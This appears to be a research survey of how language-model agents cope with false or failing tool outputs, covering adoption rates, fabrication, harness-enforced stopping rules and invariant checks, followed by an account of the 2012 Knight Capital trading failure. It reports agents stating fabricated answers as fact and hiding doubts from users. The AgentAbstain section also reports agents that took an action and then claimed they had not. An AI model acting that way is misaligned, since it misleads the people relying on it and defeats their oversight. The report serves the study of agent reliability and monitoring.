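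Language models may make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where questions usually had more options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. So when both models in a Helm pair were wrong, comparing their answers would have revealed the problem only 40% of the time on average.

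Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key would lead many models to choose the same answer. The measure also leaves out how often two models are both wrong on the same question, which a designer would need to know to fill in a table like the one above.

Choosing models from different companies makes their errors only a little more independent. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and about 7 points more often on Hugging Face. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues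 found the same pattern in separate work from 2025. The models studied are now old, but the pattern gives no reason to expect stronger models to make more independent errors.

Shared errors also affect models that grade other models' work, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. In the Helm data, the grading models overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of grader and model against known answers.

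An independent second source can be worth having even if it is less accurate. Suppose the shop can check its forecaster against a rival that is right 90% of the time but shares half its errors, perhaps because both buy the same weather data. It could instead use its own sales records, which are right 80% of the time but err independently. If the agent buys only when both sources agree, using the rival earns slightly more at c = 3 (0.69 per recommended batch against 0.66), while using the sales records earns more at c = 5 (0.62 against 0.59). With the records, the agent skips more good batches but buys fewer than half as many bad ones.

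## Whether language-model agents notice bad inputs

An age limit or a range check catches only the kinds of error its designer anticipated. A language model reads the content of its inputs, so it might also notice errors nobody anticipated, such as a search result naming the wrong head of government. Several experiments in 2026 tested this by giving agents false information through their tools, the programs a model can call to search, calculate or fetch data.

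### How often agents use false returns

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools. The agents answered 418 factual questions using web search, solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code, and summarized papers and novels through a sub-agent, a second language model that reports on a document. The researchers altered what each tool returned. In the main test, the search results gave a plausible wrong answer, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. The code executor's numbers were wrong by a factor of 1.01 to 2, and half of them also had the wrong sign. The sub-agent's summary contained one false main claim.

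The adoption rate is how often the agent's final answer uses the false content, counting only cases in which that content reached the agent. An agent may adopt false content because it has no better answer, so the override rate covers only items that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
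|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

False web search results displaced more than half of the answers that the models could give correctly without searching. For example, all 14 models answered correctly on their own that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after a search.

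Four stronger models did somewhat better. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of 49% to 59% and override rates of 33% to 40%. These samples are small, and the 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%.

The agents did catch absurd values much more often than plausible ones, as a range check would. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the adoption rate fell to 12.6%. For the code executor, the rate was 56% when the false number had the right sign and 15% when the sign was wrong. It was also much higher for logarithms (57%) than for addition (13%), probably because a wrong logarithm is hard to spot without redoing the calculation.

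The search test was severe in that the researchers rewrote the relevant results of every search, so searching again could not expose the error. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters for an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The agent scored 44.8 out of 100 on a set of questions with accurate search results, 22.3 with no results and 4.7 with misleading results throughout. It scored 39.1 when an early result was misleading but later searches could return accurate ones.

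### Faults with and without an error message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much agents depend on error messages to notice faults. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated file systems, travel booking sites and similar environments, with at most one fault per run. Some faults produced an error message because a tool timed out, was missing or had a renamed parameter. With the others, the call succeeded but returned wrong content, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. Another model then read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

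Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message, 58.8% of runs with a silent fault, and 26.8% of runs where the call had worked. By Bayes' rule, an agent's complaint multiplies the odds of a silent fault by only about 2.2, compared with 4 for an unsold batch in the shop's case. If the agent doesn't complain, the odds fall by less than half. An owner can treat a complaint as weak evidence of a fault, but can take little reassurance when the agent doesn't complain.

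Noticing a fault did not clearly help agents recover from it. About 56% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same task, whether or not the agent had noticed the fault. Among runs with the same type of fault, Kraishan found that agents that noticed it recovered somewhat more often, but differences between models could partly explain this. The measure is noisy, since two fault-free runs matched only 63% of the time. It compares the final state of the files and bookings, so it misses a wrong number that the agent only reports to the user.

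Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, assigned one of nine types of fault to each of 2,100 runs, and graded the final answers. The agents answered correctly in 45.6% of runs. In 37.1% they failed honestly, by reporting that the data were unavailable or giving no result. In the remaining 17.3% they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, which Kaynar and colleagues call fabrication. The fabrication rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, and was about 19% for both Llama-3.1-70B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

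Agents fabricated most often, in 38.3% of runs, when a tool returned only part of the data. When the system denied permission to read a file, they fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. To confirm that the returned content made the difference, the researchers repeated the experiment with the fault at the same point and varied only that content. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial.

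"Fabrication" is too strong a word for some of these answers. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows" when the true figure was $48,750. It correctly added up the rows it received but didn't notice that half were missing. Such errors are hard to catch afterwards because every number in the answer can be traced to data the agent actually received.

All these faults were artificial, but similar ones occur in practice. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) cites a production system in which an agent mistook a stored web error page for content and produced a confident, invented analysis. A person reading the output was the first to catch 70% of the silent failures in that system. The experimental rates apply only to runs with a fault, and the experiments don't show how common such faults are. If one run in a hundred had a fault like those in Kaynar and colleagues' tests, about one run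 in 600 would have a fault and end in fabrication.

### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Agents sometimes question a tool's output in their reasoning and then use it anyway. Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning behind answers that had adopted a false number from the code executor. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B mentioned a conflict in 96% of these cases and the correct value in 64%, but warned the user in 7%. The smaller Qwen3-30B mentioned a conflict in 88% and the correct value in 73%, but warned the user in none. "Conflict" here includes doubts about rounding and formatting, but a model that wrote down the correct value clearly could have used it.

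The same comparison is less informative for the GPT and Gemini models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning, which can leave out doubts that appear in the full version. Summaries from the two GPT models mentioned a conflict in 4% and 14% of the code cases.

Warnings were rare across all 14 models. In the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that used false content came with a warning, and Muse-Glimmer-30B gave most of those warnings. Without that model, the share was 1.5%. Someone who reads only the final answers would rarely learn that the agent had doubts. An agent can also conclude that a source is useless but keep consulting it, which is one reason to have the harness decide when to stop using it.

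Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three of the models, recorded just after the code executor returned a result. Among the results that the models went on to accept, the classifier distinguished false ones from correct ones almost perfectly. This shows that the models' internal states contained information about whether a result was false, but not that the models could use it. The classifier learned from labelled examples, which an agent doing a task does not have.

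### When following the tool is reasonable

Yang and colleagues note that a high adoption rate does not by itself show overreliance, because agents call tools to get information they lack. Suppose an agent's own arithmetic is right 85% of the time, about the average in their tests, and a code executor is right 99% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree and one is right, the odds are about 17 to 1 that it is the executor. Always following the executor is therefore the better policy, even though it occasionally means discarding a correct answer. The experiments made the tool wrong every time without telling the agent, so they penalize a policy that works well with an ordinary tool.

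The agent should depart from that policy when the content gives it a reason, such as a negative result for a power of a positive number, or when it can easily check the answer. The models could often have checked. Six of them adopted false numbers 40.2% of the time when the numbers came from the code executor, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same numbers in the question. Part of this difference may be obedience, because the prompt in the executor test told the agent to "Use the tool to solve the problem." For the search questions, where the prompt only mentioned that a tool was available, the models adopted false content about equally often from the tool and from the user.

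In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, agents answered four-option questions about long documents they could not see, with almost no information except a sub-agent's report. They were right 40% of the time without the report and 99% of the time with an accurate one, so following it was sensible. When the report was false, the adoption rate was 95%. The override rate was 92%, but some of the answers counted as known were probably lucky guesses.

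In *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026), four small instruction-following models answering 542 factual questions followed a tool almost regardless of whether it was right. When the models had the wrong answer and the tool had the right one, they followed the tool in 86% to 93% of cases. When the models were right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases.

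#### A frozen model as the tool

An agent can also defer to a prediction, as the shop's agent does with its forecast. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) studied this with an agent that had to sort scientific papers into 40 subjects. The agent could use a graph neural network, a model that classifies a paper from its features and its citation links. The researchers had trained the network beforehand and kept it fixed.

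The agent built on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the network 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, depending on the group of papers. The agent was instructed to consult its tools first, which helps explain why it called the network but not why it almost always accepted the result. The network could also provide an anomaly score, which the instructions described as a sign that the prediction was likely wrong. In 83% of cases, the agent made only one call, for the predicted subject, and never checked the score.

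To estimate how much accuracy this deference lost, Wang and Vemuri ran two other agents on the same papers. One could look up the known subjects of linked papers, and the other had no tool. They then calculated how often at least one of the three agents was right, which is the accuracy of a selector that always picks a correct agent when there is one.

| Linked papers on the same subject | Agent with network | Agent with lookup | Agent with no tool | Perfect selector |
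|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29% | 13% | 16% | 41% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 40% | 20% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 81% | 42% | 93% |

The selector is 12 to 22 percentage points more accurate than the agent that follows the network. This gap overstates how much accuracy the agent loses by deferring, because the agent with the network could not look up linked papers. It could only judge from the title and abstract instead, which was less accurate than the network in every group. A perfect selector's score also includes answers that are right by chance. If two sources are each right half the time, independently, at least one is right 75% of the time, but there may be no way to tell which.

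Wang and Vemuri next tried to close part of the gap with rules that use only information available at the time. One rule switched to the lookup agent when enough of a paper's linked papers shared a subject. This raised accuracy from 71% to 83% in the last group but lowered it from 29% to 18% in the first, where linked papers can share a subject that differs from the paper's own. Overall accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%. A trained rule that also used the network's confidence and the number of links reached 49.6%, compared with 65.6% for the perfect selector.

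They then estimated that no rule using the same information could recover more than about a third of the gap. On a second dataset, of Wikipedia articles, the estimate was 12% to 14%. Improving the rule would therefore probably not help much without better evidence about which source is right in a given case.

Deferring less to the network did not help either. Agents built on two other small models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, agreed with it only 53% and 60% of the time. They classified 32% and 36% of the papers correctly, while the network alone classified 49% correctly.

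### Larger models

The studies give conflicting results on whether larger models defer more. In Wang and Vemuri's experiment, agreement with the network rose from 60% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. All three models are small by current standards. The smallest was also much less accurate than the network, so most of its disagreements were mistakes.

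Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted false tool results less often. GPT-5.4-mini adopted 72% of false search results, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano adopted 83%. There were exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, adopted slightly more false numbers from the code executor than GPT-OSS-20B did. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), the more capable model also did better. False tool results cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 100% to 81.5% for Claude Sonnet and to 72.4% for the smaller Claude Haiku, though each model had fewer than 30 corrupted trials.

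These findings are compatible because the tools differed. Wang and Vemuri's network was working normally and was usually more accurate than the agent's own reading, so a model that got better at using tools would agree with it more. Yang and colleagues' tools were wrong, and a larger model is more likely to know the right answer. Varlamov and colleagues found both effects in one test of a 70-billion-parameter model. It followed correct tool outputs 96% of the time and kept 21% of its own correct answers when the tool was wrong, both higher rates than the small models had. But when the tool returned an error message, the model declined to answer only 44% of the time, compared with 74% to 99% for the small models.

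Agents that do well with accurate inputs can still do badly with false ones. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tested data-analysis agents that completed 92% to 99% of their tasks when tool returns were accurate. Their success rates dropped by 26 to 39 percentage points when the returns were corrupted. In the search experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 52.7 with no search results, compared with 22.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, but GPT-4o scored only 2.8 with misleading results throughout. The newest models may do better, but the four main studies did not test them as agents. Kaynar and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, but only to grade answers.

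### Reasoning before answering

Two of the studies suggest that reasoning helps. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B adopted 58% of false search results, compared with 76% for the ordinary version. With the code executor, the rates were 19% and 38%. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% and honest failures became less common, while the share of correct answers stayed the same.

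Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found the opposite for noticing. The reasoning models treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but did not recover more often. The difference in noticing was largest for the Qwen pair and not statistically significant for the DeepSeek pair.

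The way Kraishan measured noticing may explain part of the conflict. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it was counted as not noticing. A reasoning model may deal with a problem in its private reasoning and try something else, which would fit the more frequent changes of action. For an owner, the final answer usually matters more than whether the agent comments on a fault, and both studies that graded final answers favour reasoning. However, reasoning gives only limited protection. DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model, was the least prone to fabrication of Kaynar and colleagues' four agents, but it still fabricated in 27% of the runs with partial data.

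## Making language-model agents stop

An agent must both recognize bad results and stop requesting more. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately, using a search tool whose failures they controlled.

The agents answered questions that required combining two facts. For each question, an agent could search ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts it needed, and take up to eight actions, including the final answer. When the search tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's set in the normal format. The tool followed one of six patterns: it worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failed results, or worked for two results and then failed permanently. No simple rule does well on all six, because an agent that leaves at the first bad result misses what the tool would return after recovering,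 and one that never leaves wastes all its actions when the tool never works.

After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent's conversation for a one-word judgment, useful or useless. Every agent whose judgments they recorded called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions and searched on the rest until their actions ran out. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached five useless judgments in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

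Most of the agents called a paragraph with the needed facts useful 77% to 98% of the time when they first retrieved it, and Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time, so the agents weren't calling everything useless. Optimism about further searching doesn't explain the behaviour well either, since Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where it estimated that answering at once was better.

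### Why success rates are not enough

An agent can score well without responding to the evidence. Suppose one agent always saves its answer for its last action, and another answers after five useless results. If the source is dead, both answer from memory, probably about equally well. But if the limit rises from 8 actions to 16, the first agent makes eight more pointless searches, while the second still stops after five.

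An agent that answers more often after longer runs of bad results may not be reacting to those results. On a source that is dead from the start, the run grows with every step, so an agent that always answers at its sixth action would show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared histories of the same length. Their contrast is the probability of answering when the agent has judged every result so far useless, minus the probability when it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The contrast is zero for an agent that goes by the clock or the deadline, and positive for one that stops because useless results have piled up.

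All four open models had a slightly negative contrast, between −2 and −11 percentage points. A negative contrast is not necessarily a fault, because an agent that has already found something useful may reasonably answer. But in a further analysis that accounted for this, each additional useless judgment lowered the smaller models' probability of answering by one or two percentage points, when it should have raised that probability.

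### Telling the agent more

Agents had some excuse to keep searching, because the basic prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. The researchers added such information in various combinations. The table shows results for two of the models, with success averaged over the six patterns and the contrast in percentage points.

| Change | Llama-3.1-8B: success | contrast | Qwen3-8B: success | contrast |
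|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | −2 | 44.8% | −6 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 26.9% | −19 | 42.3% | −32 |
| Stated budget | 31.2% | −10 | 46.4% | −20 |
| Stated budget and price per call | 31.7% | −17 | 45.8% | −19 |
| Stopping rule in the prompt | 26.7% | +9 | 43.9% | −18 |
| Visible count of useless results | 26.6% | −14 | 42.6% | −15 |
| Rule enforced by the harness | 32.8% | +37 | 47.4% | +33 |
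| Stated budget and enforced rule | 33.7% | +27 | 47.8% | +20 |

Permission made Qwen3-8B answer earlier, but indiscriminately. When the tool was going to recover after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

Stating a budget, with a countdown, raised success by making the small models answer before time ran out. When the source was dead, they gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action. With 16 actions, the typical answer moved to the sixteenth, and the models made roughly twice as many searches with no gain in success. The budget therefore works as a deadline, which may be enough for an owner if searches are free and the deadline is short.

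The small models still waited for the deadline when each call deducted 0.05 points and a correct answer earned 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the penalty by answering almost every question regardless of the evidence. Its success rate was 66%, compared with 61% under the enforced rule on the same 200 questions. Only the newer runs included fixes for formatting errors, which may account for part of that lead.

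The prompt told agents to stop and answer from their own knowledge after five useless results in a row. Among the open models, only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed this rule, and only partly. The others may have lost count, so the researchers also wrote each judgment and the running total into the conversation and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering. The three small models still didn't stop at the required count.

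### Moving the count into the harness

Under the enforced rule, the harness keeps the count instead of the agent. After each result, it prompts the agent for the one-word judgment. A useless result adds one to the count, and a useful result resets it to zero. When the count reaches five, the harness removes the search actions for that turn, so the agent can only answer. This rule is a crude variant of CUSUM in which a single useful result erases all the evidence so far.

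Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5's success on a dead source rose from zero to 38%. Doubling the budget did not change the typical stopping point. The main results held on 300 new questions, for which the researchers had written down their predictions beforehand.

The extra judgment calls cost money, but the harness can often avoid them by searching the agent's written reasoning for phrases that dismiss the result. For three of the four open models, this kept the success rate within about one point of the original rule's. Even a crude test of whether the result shared enough words with the question did about as well as the agent's own judgment, since the failed results were about unrelated topics. When the researchers instead used on-topic paragraphs that lacked the needed facts, the open models recognized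 84% to 97% of them as useless, and the rule still helped.

These gains depend on a scoring system that penalizes a wrong answer no more than silence. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 40% of its forced answers, so by the break-even formula it should answer only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than two-thirds of the reward for a right one. The small models were right only 15% to 17% of the time when answering after five useless results, so for them the penalty would have to be less than about a fifth of the reward. Where errors are heavily penalized, the harness can end the search at the same point but have the agent report that it found nothing.

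#### Sources that recover later

Zhang and colleagues chose a limit of five failures because it worked best on 100 practice questions, where no failing source took more than three results to recover. When they later tested sources that recovered after five failures, the rule ended the search just before the source started working. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41% to 20%, and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29%. The two weaker models' success rates did not fall, because they rarely succeeded on these sources even without the rule.

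An owner can weigh this loss against the gain on sources that never recover. For Qwen3-8B, the rule gained 14.6 points on a source that never recovered and lost 21.3 on one that recovered after five failures. If every source that fails five times behaves in one of these two ways, the rule is a net gain when fewer than about 41% of them recover. For Qwen3-32B, the threshold is about 64%. The owner needs some record of how often sources recover, because an experiment with invented failure patterns can't measure that.

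#### Claude Sonnet 5 and reasoning models

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose unaided stopping partly followed the evidence. Its contrast was +12 points, measured from the known timing of the failures because the researchers hadn't saved most of its judgments. It answered 69 of 100 questions on a dead source. But of the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect, Sonnet 5 ran out of actions on 29 when working without the rule. The rule raised its success on a dead source from 40% to 51%, but the 2.2-point gain across all six patterns was too small to distinguish from chance. Sonnet 5 also had the highest unaided success rate, so newer models may well need such a rule less.

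Longer reasoning did not have the same effect. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised the share of questions it answered with a dead source from 11% to 97%. But it also answered too soon when the source was about to recover, responding before it got any real result on 47% of questions when the tool failed only twice. Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to use search, sometimes stopped too early and sometimes continued too long. With a dead source, it gave up after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched to the end on 45%.

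### Warnings, blocking and permission to give no answer

In these experiments the agent could tell that a result was useless. A wrong number from a database gives it much less evidence of a problem, so the harness has to produce that evidence as well as act on it. Dip and colleagues' harness, SilentGuard, does this with invariants, which are relations that must hold if the database applies its filters correctly. Suppose an agent asks how many liver samples come from women, and the database ignores the condition on sex and returns 120, the count of all liver samples. The harness also asks for the number of liver samples that do not come from women and the number of all liver samples. The first two counts should add up to the third. If the database ignores the condition on sex each time, all three queries return 120, so the first two add up to 240, not 120.

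Dip and colleagues compared several ways of using this check on tasks where the agent counted catalogue records. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers when the database had a silent fault, for seven open models on average and for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

| | Open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
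| Warning | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning, and permission to give no answer | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| SilentGuard withholds the value | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

The warnings lowered the open models' stated confidence from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43, but the models usually gave the number anyway. Adding one sentence that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut their wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%, so much of the problem was that they treated a number as required. With that sentence but without the check, 73.3% of answers were wrong. Even with both, the error rate ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model, while no open model exceeded 4% under SilentGuard.

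How well blocking works depends on the evidence used to decide what to block. When Dip and colleagues had another language model judge the results without seeing the check's extra queries, and blocked whatever it rejected, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. SilentGuard itself missed faults that satisfy its invariants. On six kinds of fault that the researchers devised after finishing the design, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and it also reduced correct answers from 38.9% to 19.0%.

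The system in *Outcome Monitors* lets the agent decide whether to stop relying on a tool. It learns rules from normal tool results, such as that prices are always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the system attaches a note that names the rule and lists other tools the agent could use. Across four models, these notes raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. The gain came from the list of tools, since notes without it did no better than no notes, and restoring it added 11.4 points. After a note, agents switched to a listed tool about half the time and stopped calling tools altogether in only 4% of cases.

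So a warning can work when it points the agent to an alternative, provided the detector fires. In tests with faults based on real incidents, the learned rules caught 83% of violations in structured values such as numbers and categories, but only 22% of corrupted passages of text. The notes didn't raise completion in those tests, partly because agents finished about two-thirds of the tasks without them. Dip and colleagues also tried Outcome Monitors on their counting tasks, where 72.2% of answers were still wrong. The learned rules fired in only 3.5% of the faulty runs, because a wrong count usually looks like a correct one.

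### Training agents to retry, switch or stop

Training might teach the agent itself when to stop. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on customer-service tasks with unreliable tools. In some tasks retrying could work, and in others the agent had to switch tools. In the rest, every route was blocked, so the right response was to give up and escalate.

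On 402 tasks that the model had not trained on, tool faults cut its success rate from 64.3% to 20.1%. Training raised it to 26.4%, notes in the prompt without training raised it to 36.9%, and the two together raised it to 40.8%. The notes listed alternative tools, rules for retrying and escalating, and estimates of how often agents had recovered from each kind of error. The fixed alternatives and rules contributed much more than the initial estimates, which fits the finding about tool lists in *Outcome Monitors*. But when a tool returned false facts, the notes slightly lowered success, from 33.8% to 29.2%, perhaps because advice about handling errors doesn't much help an agent that doesn't notice them.

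None of this shows that the model learned to stop. The reward gave no credit for stopping correctly when every route was blocked, because Chen and colleagues feared that rewarding agents for giving up would teach them to do so too soon. The final tests also left out the impossible tasks. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) also trains agents to recover from tool errors so that they can finish the task, and it improved Qwen3-8B's error recovery by 5.7%.

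A reward for stopping would need matching tasks in which stopping is wrong. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 such pairs. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or query the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a broken tool. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models carried out 81% of the tasks they should have and held back on 59% of those they shouldn't have carried out. A model that completed the task it should have was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the other task in the pair, so getting better at tasks may not make a model better at stopping.

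The models succeeded on an average of 56% of pairs when a tool failed but only 28% when pieces of evidence conflicted, and conflicting evidence is more like a degraded signal. They also showed something like the gap between judging and acting that Zhang and colleagues found. In 74% of the cases where an agent failed to stop over a problem that emerged during the task, it had already received the relevant tool result.

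Seven models stopped only after cancelling a customer's flight, when they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Counting bad results can't prevent a harmful first action, so the harness has to require a check before anything irreversible. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then claimed it hadn't. The owner therefore has to rely on the log of actions rather than the agent's account of them.

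### Dividing the decision, and setting the threshold

The agent is better placed to interpret individual results. It can recognize an irrelevant page that no programmer anticipated, rephrase a query, or see that a second source covers the same material. Zhang and colleagues gave agents a backup search tool and tested them on questions where the main source was dead. Qwen3-32B switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of these questions, and forcing it to switch after five useless results barely improved its success rate. Llama-3.1-8B switched by its fourth action on only 17%, and the forced switch raised its success rate from 5% to 22%. Capable agents may therefore need little help to leave a dead source when a backup is available.

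The harness is better than the agent at keeping count and applying the same limit every time. It also prevents the agent from using a number that has failed an exact check, even if the agent dismisses the warning. But it shouldn't block every suspicious result, which is why SilentGuard only warns about results that break a learned rule. A run of useless results is also uncertain evidence, so it is a better reason to pause a source or try another than to drop the source permanently.

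The number of useless results in a row that should make an agent stop depends on how often it labels a working source's results useless. In the main experiments, the four open models labelled between 35% and 73% of genuine results useless, often correctly, since most of the paragraphs didn't contain the needed facts. They labelled nearly all failed results useless. If results were independent, five "useless" labels in a row would multiply the odds that the source had failed by about 190 for a model at 35%, but only by about 5 for one at 73%. Search-R1 labelled 89% of genuine results useless, which makes the factor less than 2. If a supplier set the default at five for every agent, some would therefore stop on strong evidence and others on almost no evidence.

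The owner of the agent should set the threshold, because it also depends on how much harm a wrong or missed answer does and how much another search costs, and the model and its supplier usually lack this information. The owner can start by trying several values on practice tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did, but the tasks should include sources that recover late, and the scoring should penalize wrong answers. If the supplier replaces the model, the owner has to repeat the trial, since the new model may classify a different share of good results as useless.

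## How trading firms halt their own systems

Trading firms put their stopping rules into code well before anyone built agents from language models. A trading program can place thousands of orders before a person reads the first alert, so a separate layer of code checks each order before it goes out and blocks it if it breaks a limit. Firms also keep a kill switch, which stops one system or all of the firm's trading at once. Circuit breakers are a separate control that pauses trading for everybody. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes of faulty trading on August 1, 2012, although it was already subject to a federal rule on such controls.

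### Knight Capital

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, reconstructed a failure at the trading firm Knight in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. A Knight router called SMARS split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges.

The router still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was complete, and didn't retest it. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused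 the order flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work.

When the market opened on August 1, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

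Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg then started on those servers too.

### The warnings

Knight had several signs that something was wrong, but none of them could stop the router. The earliest were 97 emails that an internal system sent to a group of staff from about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30. The emails named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

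Once trading began, another part of Knight's order system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. The SEC notes that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This comparison would have been an exact test, like SilentGuard's check that two counts add up to a third, because child orders should never total more than their parent order.

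The surplus trades went into a holding account with a $2 million limit. The unwanted purchases and sales totaled about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times that limit. At a steady rate, they would have passed it in about a second. But exceeding the limit did not stop the trading, because Knight had not connected the account to anything that could block an order.

At the open, senior staff saw the positions building up on a monitoring screen called PMON. The screen didn't display the limits, so a viewer had to know them already. It raised no alerts, and its figures became inaccurate during heavy trading. The holding account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

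Knight had one automatic limit on the router's prices, which kept each order within 9.5% of the best quoted price at the time the order arrived. The limit did not cover orders received before the open for the opening auction, including the 212 orders. Elsewhere in the firm, one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading. If disconnecting a healthy router for a minute would have cost $100,000 in lost business, disconnecting was the better choice once the probability of a fault passed roughly 1%. The unexplained positions on the screen indicated a much higher probability than that. Staff could have switched the router off while they looked for the cause.

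The firm paid a $12 million penalty in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule.

### What carries over to a bad upstream signal

The fault at Knight was in its own router, which mishandled correct customer orders. By contrast, when a price feed or forecast degrades, the program works as designed but uses wrong information.

Knight also had a failure of that kind ten months earlier, in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery test, one desk kept using the test data to generate live quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It then restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after any execution, and added the test data to a checklist. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems. It also had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale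 data.

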